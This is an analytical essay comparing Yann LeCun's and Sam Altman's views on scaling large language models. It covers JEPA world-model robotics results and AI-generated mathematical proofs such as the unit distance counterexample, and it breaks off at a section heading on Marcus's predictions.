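If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Cutting the error rate to a tenth only lets the model write answers ten times as long with the same chance of being correct.

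The formula follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions are wrong for current models. Most tokens only finish a word or a routine phrase, so the risk of error is concentrated in a few decisions. More importantly, a model that writes out its reasoning can detect a contradiction and backtrack. Suppose it goes off course with probability 0.001 at each token and, once off course, recovers with probability 0.05 at each token. The chance that it is on course then settles at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.001), or about 98%, however long it writes.

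Experiments also contradict the formula's main prediction that longer attempts should fail more often. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges, models kept improving the longer they worked, which they could not have done if they were unable to correct any of their mistakes.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. No model catches all its mistakes, and those it misses can build up over a long piece of work, which fits Altman's remark about very long tasks. This is less of a problem for work a model can easily check, such as a program that comes with tests, than for work that is hard to check, such as a business plan.

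LeCun's alternative has the same problem. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, acknowledges that its model's predictions become less accurate as each one builds on the last. To limit these errors, the robot carries out one action, looks at the scene again and makes a new plan. A coding agent does much the same when it runs its program after every change.

LeCun may now rely on the formula less. When Manyika asked him about the limitations of LLMs, he listed three, and compounding errors were not among them. He said that the physical world is too unpredictable for exact prediction, that LLMs lack a world model to plan with, and that developers can't train them for every question. Experts can supply good answers to common questions, but there is always a "long tail" of others, and a system that seemed brilliant can look stupid on an unfamiliar version of a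 basic question. He granted that programs and proofs are different, because a system can check those itself. That exception matters because it lets developers train on far more problems than experts could answer by hand.

### Planning without a world model

LeCun thinks an intelligent system should solve a new problem by searching for a solution, with one part proposing possible answers and another checking them. To check actions in the world, the system needs a world model, which lets it try out sequences of actions internally and choose one that leads to its goal. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes LeCun as calling this the only way to build a reliable agent. LeCun concedes that search is no cure-all, because the number of possible solutions to most interesting problems grows too quickly to go through them all.

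LeCun says a "pure LLM" produces one token after another. It doesn't search, and it never optimises the answer as a whole. Some systems generate many answers and use a second network to choose the best, but he doesn't count these as pure LLMs. He considers their method a "very primitive" form of search because it works with strings of tokens rather than abstract representations.

This definition makes the dispute harder to settle. If an LLM with reinforcement learning, software tools and a way of selecting among its answers reached human level, Altman could say that scaling LLMs had worked, while LeCun could say that the same system was no longer an LLM. LeCun's claim is most informative when it also covers these hybrids, and current evidence bears on that broader claim.

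Some of the evidence supports him. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi trips. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when asked to detour. It had apparently learned the directions without forming a reliable map. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that LLMs make many mistakes when users upload maps and ask questions about them. But the taxi model is weak evidence about today's leading systems, which learn from a much wider range of material than route directions.

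LeCun's view also has support inside a leading LLM developer. According to 凤凰网, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in a paper that LLMs lack the creative leaps of human genius. Zahavy proposes that AI systems run simulations in virtual environments to develop physical intuition before deriving formulas or writing code.

However, LLM agents already do work that requires some planning. Fixing a fault in a large program, for example, requires predicting how a change will affect the rest of the code. In the tests described in the previous section, recent models also gained more from extra working time than older ones did, which is hard to explain if they only continue text without planning ahead. But an agent can often run the program and see what happens, so success at coding is only partial evidence that it can predict consequences.

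In a narrow sense, an LLM is already a world model. Its world consists of text, its only action is to add a token, and it predicts what is likely to follow. Doing this well can require some representation of the things the text describes. It is unclear how accurate that representation is for things people rarely put into words, such as how hard to grip a paper cup. Mitchell cautions that "world model" has become a label for everything current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

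### Discrete symbols and continuous data

LeCun's most important argument is that the method LLMs use to predict text doesn't work for video. A language has a finite vocabulary, so an LLM with 100,000 tokens can give each one a probability and learn from how accurate its predictions were. But even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 10^473,000 possible versions, too many for a model to give each a probability. According to The Decoder, LeCun calls the possible futures "basically an infinite list of possibilities".

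Much of the detail is also unpredictable in principle. A video of a garden, for example, doesn't determine exactly where every leaf will be a second later. LeCun told Gamble that he worked on this problem for more than 15 years and essentially failed for the first ten, because he was trying to predict video pixel by pixel. Other researchers have since cut images into small squares and fed them to large models as if they were words, but LeCun thinks this doesn't work very well.

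The distinction explains why LeCun accepts that LLMs succeed at mathematics and programming but still expects them to fail in robotics. A proof is a sequence of symbols that contains all the relevant information, with no sensor noise or hidden objects. In Seoul, he said that the approach does very well at tasks with predictable sequences, such as coding and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable. An LLM that could do the housework in an unfamiliar home would refute his view.

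LeCun's distinction leaves out another difference between proofs and housework. A computer or a mathematician can check a proof decisively, and developers can use such checks for reinforcement learning. Discreteness and checkability usually go together, but they lead to different forecasts. For example, choosing a research project for the next five years is a task in words, but nobody can check the answer quickly. If discreteness matters most, scaling should make LLMs good at such decisions while robots continue to struggle. If checkability matters most, LLMs should lag on these decisions, and robots could improve quickly in simulators that score every attempt. Altman's admission that models are weak at long tasks requiring judgment fits the second explanation better.

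### An old argument or a retreat?

Most of the evidence suggests that LeCun drew this line before LLMs began to succeed at mathematics. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described the same method as less suitable for continuous signals such as video than for text, which consists of discrete tokens. *VJEPA* (2026) also traces the idea of predicting and planning with abstract representations to LeCun's original proposal. He told Manyika that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before the technique took off in text, and that its success there surprised him.

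But his case has narrowed in another respect, because it now depends more on the physical world than it did in 2023. The argument from multiplying errors was about text itself, and it implied that an LLM should fail at a long proof just as it would at a robot task. LeCun now says that LLMs do very well at mathematics and code. Giving up that argument doesn't weaken his others, but it makes his case more compatible with LLMs transforming any work that people do mainly with symbols.

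### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts an abstract summary of what is missing and never tries to fill in every pixel. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 as follows:

1. They cut a video clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hid some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turned each visible block into a list of numbers, known as an embedding or representation.
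3. A second network, the predictor, received these embeddings and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicted the embeddings of the hidden blocks.
4. Another copy of the encoder processed the complete clip and produced the target embeddings.
5. Training adjusted the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the predictions and the targets.

The encoder determines which details are represented, so it can keep the path of a moving ball and drop the position of each blade of grass. LeCun compares this to physics, where scientists can use a gas law to predict pressure from temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

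This method can fail if the encoder gives every input the same embedding, because the predictor is then always right even though the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Assran and colleagues prevented it by never training the copy in step 4 directly. Its parameters are a slowly updated average of the main encoder's, so the two networks can't adjust to each other and settle on a constant. Another approach, LeJEPA, requires the embeddings to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, so they can't all be the same.

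To plan, the system must also predict the effects of its actions. In a second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor that takes a robot's movements into account. They then gave the robot a picture of the goal. The system predicts the results of hundreds of possible movements, keeps those whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal's, and tries variations on them. It carries out the first action of the best plan, then repeats the process.

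### V-JEPA 2 and its robots

The first stage used 22 million videos and images, and the largest encoder had about a billion parameters. The second stage used less than 62 hours of robot video, including failed attempts. Assran and colleagues then tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory.

The robots reached a target position every time. They picked up a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. They moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a rival model that learns to imitate recorded robot actions, moved the cup in 15% and the box in 10%, even though it was pretrained on more than a million robot recordings. The team also tested Cosmos, which plans by generating video. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never succeeded in moving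 an object to a new place.

These results support LeCun's claim that predicting embeddings is a more practical way to plan than predicting pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of the field, cites further studies that also support it. But the tasks in these experiments were simple, and there were few trials. To move an object, the robot needed two pictures of intermediate steps as well as a picture of the final goal. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

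### Scaling JEPA

The largest follow-up came from LeCun's former colleagues at Meta. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as training compute grew, and a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the error of models two and four times as large. Abilities appeared in a regular order, starting with simple reaching, then moving while holding an object, then getting around an obstacle. No model could push an object towards a target until training reached about 10^22 operations.

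LeCun's architecture, JEPA, therefore has scaling laws too, and some of its abilities appear only at large scale. That fits Altman's general rule about scale, though not his bet on LLMs. The biggest run still used only about a sixth of the compute that trained the language model Chinchilla in 2022, not counting the encoder's earlier training. More compute alone may not be enough, because the fitted curve suggested the models were already close to their minimum error with the current training method and data. Training them to predict further ahead lowered that minimum.

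Zholus and colleagues also ran two vision-language-action models on the same type of real robot. Developers start with networks trained on text and images, then train them to output robot movements, so these models extend the LLM approach to robotics.

| Success rate on a real robot | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick up and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
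| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0-FAST (language-based) | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 (language-based) | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The researchers warn against treating this as a direct contest, because the language-based models received written instructions and RoboJEPA received a picture of the goal. Still, π0.5 did best on the task the researchers considered hardest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the language-based approach can't handle continuous reality. But it never lifted an object, which seems easier. Zholus and colleagues suspect that verbs such as "lift" were rare in its robot training data. If so, the failure is an example of the long-tail problem LeCun described to Manyika.

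### The first results from AMI Labs

A paper from LeCun's company, AMI Labs, attracted more attention. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) asked whether models that learn from different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way. They trained a 109-million-parameter JEPA on pairs of texts describing the same scene. Its embeddings matched those of leading image models more closely than any tested LLM's did, including one with 72 billion parameters.

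The test uses images paired with texts. For each pair, it finds the ten most similar images using an image model and the ten most similar texts using the text model, then counts how many of those images and texts are paired with each other. The small JEPA scored 0.184 and the 72-billion-parameter LLM 0.154, so even JEPA matched fewer than two of the image model's ten neighbours on average. On the same training texts, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many samples as JEPA to reach the same score.

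Press coverage overstated the paper's findings. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) presented it as possible proof that an LLM's size doesn't determine its quality, and quoted an influencer who said LeCun had been right. The paper does show that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to make text embeddings resemble image embeddings. But its test doesn't measure reasoning, planning or the ability to do useful work, and Balestriero and LeCun used a language model to write the captions in their own captioning system. Their mathematical proof also excludes JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, the kind LeCun wants for robots.

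Other evidence on JEPA is also mixed. According to the newsletter *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up*, a version called VL-JEPA outperformed standard vision-language models while training half as many parameters. But Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's own circle in late May showed that current models are brittle.

### The reply from the other side

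LeCun's opponents can answer that "language model" is an outdated name. The leading systems already process images as well as text, and the same kind of network can learn to control robots, as π0.5 does. In May 2026, the Allen Institute for AI released MolmoAct 2, an open model that reasons about a three-dimensional scene before it acts. The institute said the model substantially outperformed commercial robotics models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ai2 releases MolmoAct 2, enhancing robot intelligence in the real world* (2026).

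Generative models of the physical world have also improved. LeCun said at RAISE that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world", because video generators make up plausible details. Two months later, World Labs, a start-up founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released a model that generates what comes next in text, images, video and 3D. *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model produces up to a minute of high-resolution video from a few images, beats specialised systems at reconstructing 3D scenes, and improves with more training compute.

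Atlas shows that LeCun's statement is too broad, since a generative model can do useful work with real-world data. It doesn't refute his narrower point about planning. A generated video can look convincing enough for a film and still be wrong about whether a cup will slip, which a robot needs to predict correctly.

The two approaches can also work together. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM and got the best results for a model of its size on several video question-answering tests. They expect future robots to accept goals stated in words. If the combination proves best, that would support both LeCun's view that LLMs aren't enough on their own and Altman's decision to keep scaling them.

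### What each man stands to gain

AMI Labs announced a first funding round of $1.03 billion on 10 March 2026, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. The investors include Samsung, Jeff Bezos's investment firm and Nvidia, which also profits from scaling LLMs because it sells the chips. LeCun is the company's executive chairman, so he benefits if investors believe that LLMs are a dead end. His warnings about an AI bubble therefore deserve the same caution as Altman's confidence in scaling, since Altman benefits if investors believe that LLMs will keep improving.

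LeCun held this view before he started his company, while he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on its own LLMs. Money therefore doesn't explain where the view came from. Altman likewise believed in scaling before OpenAI had much to sell. But both men would now have a lot to lose by changing their minds.

AMI Labs has no product that outsiders could use to judge its approach. Michael Rabbat, one of its vice presidents, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase" and not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). It has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that world model companies keep quiet so that competitors can't copy them or beat them to a market.

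## The mathematical result Altman offered as evidence

LeCun accepts that LLMs do well at mathematics, and Altman took his main evidence from that field. An OpenAI model had settled a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

With three points, all three pairs can be one unit apart if the points are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. With four points in a plane, at most five of the six pairs can be one unit apart, which happens when two such triangles share a side. Seven points at the corners and centre of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 give twelve such pairs, six along the sides and six from the centre to the corners.

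### Erdős's grid and his conjecture

Nobody has a formula for the exact maximum, so mathematicians study how fast it grows. OpenAI gives two simple examples in its announcement. A row of n points has n − 1 unit distances. A square grid has about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance. In a large grid with spacing 1, a typical point has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Four lie straight along the rows and columns, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1 and gives about 6n pairs. The distance √325 works even better, with 24 neighbours for each point and about 12n pairs. A larger grid has room for distances with more neighbours, and the best choice gives about

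n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The fraction C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly, so in the long run the total grows only slightly faster than n.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat this rate. Morrison states the conjecture exactly in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*: for some constant C and every sufficiently large n, the number of pairs is at most n^(1 + C/log log n). Under this bound, the number of pairs would be less than n^1.01 once n is large enough, and the same would be true for any other fixed exponent above 1.

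Mathematicians could prove only a much weaker limit. Erdős used the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross at no more than two points to show that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(3/2). In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the limit to a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody has improved the exponent since. For a million points, that limit is 100 million pairs, leaving out the constant.

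Most experts still believed the conjecture. Nobody had beaten the grid in almost 80 years, and in 2025 three mathematicians proved a similar bound for most other ways of measuring distance. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500, as Thomas Bloom recalls in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and seven others, 2026).

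### A counterexample from number theory

The model's proof generalises Erdős's grid. The point (a, b) can be written as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, mathematicians call a + bi a Gaussian integer. Adding a complex number of size 1 moves any point by one unit, so a set of points has many unit distances if many such moves lead from one of its points to another. In the grid shrunk to a fifth of its size, one such move is adding (3 + 4i)/5.

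The moves come from factoring. The number 5 is prime among ordinary whole numbers, but among the Gaussian integers it factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5. Primes such as 13 and 17 factor in the same way. Each additional one multiplies the number of available moves but also requires a finer grid with more points. These effects nearly cancel, so the grid's advantage fades.

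The model found a way to stop the advantage from fading. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, the construction works as follows:

1. Replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of a larger number system, which mathematicians call a number field. The field's degree measures how much larger it is than the ordinary fractions.
2. Fix one prime, for example 101, and choose fields of higher and higher degree in which it splits completely. In a field of degree 2f, it splits into f pairs of factors, and the number of moves of size 1 grows exponentially with f.
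3. Represent each number as a point with f complex coordinates, and keep the points in a bounded region. In the fields chosen here, a move of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them, so it can't carry a point far outside the region.
4. Plot only one coordinate of each point. All the points now lie in a plane, and the moves still have length 1.

As f increases, the number of points and the number of unit distances both grow exponentially, but the number of unit distances grows faster. If there were 100^f points and 110^f pairs a unit distance apart, for example, the number of pairs would equal the number of points to the power of about 1.02, however large f became. An exponent that stays above 1 by a fixed amount refutes the conjecture.

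Suitable fields are hard to find because number fields usually become more complicated as their degree rises, which would cancel the gain. The proof uses infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of fields in which this complexity stays bounded. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that such towers exist. Number theorists knew them well, but hardly anyone expected them to matter for points in a plane.

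The model's proof didn't specify the new exponent. Alon and colleagues calculated one for their simplified version, using convenient choices rather than the best ones, and got 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised it to 1.014. A week after the announcement, Aaronson (2026) mentioned a claim of about 1.034 in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. The upper limit is still 4/3, so mathematicians don't know the true exponent.

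The improvement over the grid eventually becomes enormous, but a rough comparison of the two formulas suggests that Sawin's rate overtakes the grid's only when n has more than 10^21 digits. The conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, so even the tiny first exponent was enough to disprove it.

### How nine mathematicians checked the proof

Two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the theory behind class field towers. Litt soon convinced himself it was correct. He and eight other mathematicians then wrote their own complete proof, which takes only a few pages if the reader knows graduate-level number theory. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought a longer argument would have been harder to verify because fewer people would have been willing to check the details.

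One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said that he lacked the background to assess the number theory in detail and wrote instead about what the result means for AI. The group also simplified the model's proof. They found that one splitting prime was enough where the model had used many, and that a simpler kind of tower would work. People who can shorten and generalise a proof have understood it, so their verdict is much stronger than a statement that they found no errors.

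They also explained why experts had missed the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number field and take more and more points from it. Sawin showed that this gives the same rate as Erdős's grid for any field, so a mathematician who tried it would see no reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using varying fields of limited degree. He had considered letting the degree rise but thought it "a very scary dynamic" that often leads nowhere.

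The nine differed over how much the result shows about AI. Gowers would have recommended the paper to a top journal without hesitation. But he had been relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He suspected an expert could have found the construction with only a few hints. Melanie Matchett Wood thought the same group of experts could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent on the model's solution, but added that without the model nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. Arul Shankar was more impressed. He concluded that models can have original, ingenious ideas, and noted that most of this model's reasoning went into looking for a counterexample that few experts expected to exist.

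### What scientists had said

Altman named none of the scientists who had supposedly ruled out such a result, and the best-documented doubts from the previous year were milder.

In April 2025, Davis and Marcus warned in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* that models may have seen test problems during training, which would inflate their scores. That July, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician said "I'm still not worried", partly because the systems could make many attempts and submit the best. In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said GPT-5 had really helped him with a research problem. He added that "right now" it almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper that was correct and good (quoted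 in Willison 2025).

On 16 April 2026, Bloom put the unit distance problem on a list of ten leading Erdős problems, partly to show that not all of them were easy. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of them eventually, but not within a month.

These people doubted what the models of the time could do, or how soon models would improve, but none of them ruled out a solution by a future model. Other scientists may have, but unless they are named, Altman's charge remains unsupported on this point.

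Researchers also had good reason to be wary of OpenAI. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at the company, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The model had found existing papers that already contained solutions. Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the post a misrepresentation, because an "open" label on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, commented "this is embarrassing", and LeCun wrote, "Hoisted by their own GPTards." Weil later deleted the post.

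GPT-5 had done something useful, because finding a forgotten solution in an obscure paper can save mathematicians years of work. But Bloom, Hassabis and LeCun were right that it hadn't discovered anything new, and their criticism doesn't imply that a model could never solve an open problem. Seven months later, Bloom helped write the paper that confirmed the unit distance result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that critics can't give up a position when the data contradict it.

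### From new knowledge to scaling

The unit distance result supports Altman's conclusion that LLMs can produce new knowledge. Nobody knew that the conjecture was false, and the model showed that it was. Wang suspects that the model drew on earlier work about class field towers, which its paper should have cited. But even if the model only combined existing ideas, mathematicians also make discoveries that way, and they had missed this combination for decades.

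It is harder to tell whether scaling deserves the credit. OpenAI said the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem or given it a program for searching through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues write that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. OpenAI also released a shortened version of the model's reasoning.

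Those details make it unlikely that a purpose-built mathematics program produced the result. But the announcement doesn't give the model's size, its training data, the computing power used for pretraining and reinforcement learning, or the number of Erdős problems the model failed to solve. The number of failures matters because, as Litt points out, the best autonomous AI mathematics so far had come from running models on whole lists of problems and keeping the successes. Wood likewise warned that readers don't see all the times a model has wrongly claimed a proof.

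OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of test-time compute. This is the right kind of experiment because it varies the compute and holds the problem fixed. But it covers only one kind of scaling, and OpenAI ran it after learning that its models could solve the problem. To show that pretraining or reinforcement learning was decisive, the company would need to compare models that differed only in how much of that training they had received.

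A later experiment suggests that a new and larger model may not have been necessary. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many AI agents work on a research problem in rounds and pass on their partial results, objections and failures. Its developers gave it the unit distance problem, running it on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds, it had produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's solution.

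This is only partial evidence, because the developers already knew from OpenAI's result that the problem was worth the effort, and a draft that reaches the main idea isn't the same as a proof that nine experts have checked. But it does suggest that organisation and test-time compute can produce some of the gains that one might otherwise attribute to a better model. Altman could count the extra test-time compute as scaling too. If so, the result supports scaling in a broad sense but is weak evidence on whether bigger pretraining runs were responsible.

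### From the Jacobian conjecture to Riemann

In May, Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians couldn't dismiss as easier than expected, and within five months it had.

The next famous conjecture to be disproved was the Jacobian conjecture, in July. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one set of coordinates into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. The news broke in a "tiny social media post", according to the headline of an article in The Conversation cited in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

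The Jacobian counterexample is a single explicit map, so anyone with algebra software can check it quickly. In a post that month, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. That makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't explain how Fable found the map or how much computing power the search took.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, and it is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. An earlier article in the same newsletter put OpenAI's spending on it in the millions, a rare public indication of what such a result costs.

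On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372, while Williams counts 706. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many rules, each linking two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It holds that no efficient method can reliably distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied together from those in which hardly any can, unless efficient methods exist for a huge class of problems that computer scientists consider intractable. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can reliably give even a slightly better approximation than the standard method, with the same exception.

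Another result, L = BPL, shows that if a computer with very little memory can solve a yes-or-no problem using random coin flips, with a small chance of error, it can also solve the problem without them.

Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She found OpenAI's paper too badly written to read without AI help, and thought many of its citations were irrelevant. But she said the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code", a mathematical device unlike those researchers had been using. This goes beyond the unit distance result, whose main ingredients already existed. The paper came with a version of the proof that Lean, a program for checking proofs, had verified, so checking it didn't require reading the paper.

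OpenAI said that an internal frontier model had produced the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a later report by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine that most of them came from a single prompt. His claim covers the release as a whole, so it doesn't establish how the model proved the Unique Games Conjecture or L = BPL. It also leaves out how much computing power each proof took, and a single prompt can start a few minutes of work or several weeks.

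Human experts had worked through at least one major AI proof by mid-October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and quoted a mathematician who called the implications "staggering".

A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, produced it with Claude, the company's LLM. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. His hypothesis puts the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean code and also covers a family of related functions that govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

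The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent checkers also accepted every step, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false one.

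Alpöge and Claude worked very differently from the single-prompt model. According to Torres's summary of Kakaes's report, the proof took months of repeated work under expert guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes setting the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler problem. Alpöge writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

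Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the step for which Alpöge credits Claude most. Mathematicians long ago proved a related hypothesis about curves using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge admits that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, and a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

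An LLM therefore did not produce the Riemann proof on its own, but the proof is better evidence than the unit distance result that an LLM can contribute a decisive new idea. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because solving them seems to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Published accounts describe the collaboration in detail but include much less about computing power, so the proof adds little to the case that scale was the cause.

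### Marcus's objection

The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company had explained almost nothing about its method. OpenAI referred to the "same procedure" and "an unreleased model". Marcus asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had repeatedly revised its work using Lean's feedback. He also asked about the architecture, the training data and the failure rate. He argued that, without answers, it was unclear whether the system was a real step toward AGI, because it could "just be a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data", with no ability outside mathematics.

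In May, Marcus had called the unit distance result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, so he wasn't dismissing the mathematics. His objection was also consistent with his criticism after the 2025 Olympiad, when he pointed out in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* how little either company had revealed about its system.

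Secrecy about the method can't make a verified proof wrong, because Lean checks the steps without any information about who or what wrote them. Marcus questions what caused the results and how general the ability behind them is. Altman would have to establish both to use the results as evidence for scaling.

Later disclosures partly answer this question. If most of the October results came from a single prompt, then experts were not steering the model towards each solution. But the report doesn't describe what happened after the prompt. The model could have written one long argument, or it could have made thousands of attempts and used Lean to discard the failures. Either would count as a single prompt, but they would have very different implications for problems that no program can check.

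The unit distance proof is better evidence against Marcus's more dismissive explanation. The model wrote its argument in ordinary mathematical language and human experts checked it, so Lean wasn't needed to correct a weak model's errors. A model "not trained specifically for mathematics" may still have been trained heavily on it, because developers of general-purpose reasoning models often use problems with checkable answers for reinforcement learning.

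The variety of systems also suggests that these results don't depend on a narrow trick. Models from OpenAI and from Anthropic have solved famous problems, and agents running on a Google model recovered the main idea of one solution. Some worked alone and others with an expert. All of them used a large LLM, probably trained with extensive reinforcement learning, and plenty of computing power for each problem. Scale in that broad sense likely contributed to their success.

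But these systems also all work in mathematics, where a correct answer can eventually be recognised with near certainty. Williams observes that the ability to solve the hardest problems in mathematics may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. Proving more theorems, however famous, can't settle whether the ability extends further. That requires evidence from work where no proof checker is available.

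## How the predictions of both sides turned out

Altman's accusation is partly about forecasting. He says a generation of scientists was wrong about scaling and too sure of its view. Few well-known predictions in this debate included a deadline, and even fewer included a probability, so both sides can easily remember having been right.

### The object on the table

LeCun made the skeptics' clearest failed prediction in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everybody knows the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this. He concluded that a model trained on text was "never gonna learn about this", even if it was a "GPT-5000".

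OpenAI's best public models at the time were versions of GPT-3. GPT-4 came out fourteen months later and answered the question correctly. The text-only model behind the original ChatGPT could usually answer such questions too, including versions with other objects. This weakens two objections that a defender of LeCun could raise: that GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and that the podcast had put an explanation of the example on the internet. A model could learn the rule from text that never mentions this particular table, if thousands of sentences about trays, trucks and shelves imply it.

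The example also supports Altman's complaint about certainty, because LeCun said that no model, however large, could learn such things from text. It would have been reasonable in 2022 to predict that models would learn them slowly and unreliably. Still, an answer in words doesn't show that a model can predict a physical scene well enough to act in it, which is the ability LeCun now stresses.

### Marcus and the wall

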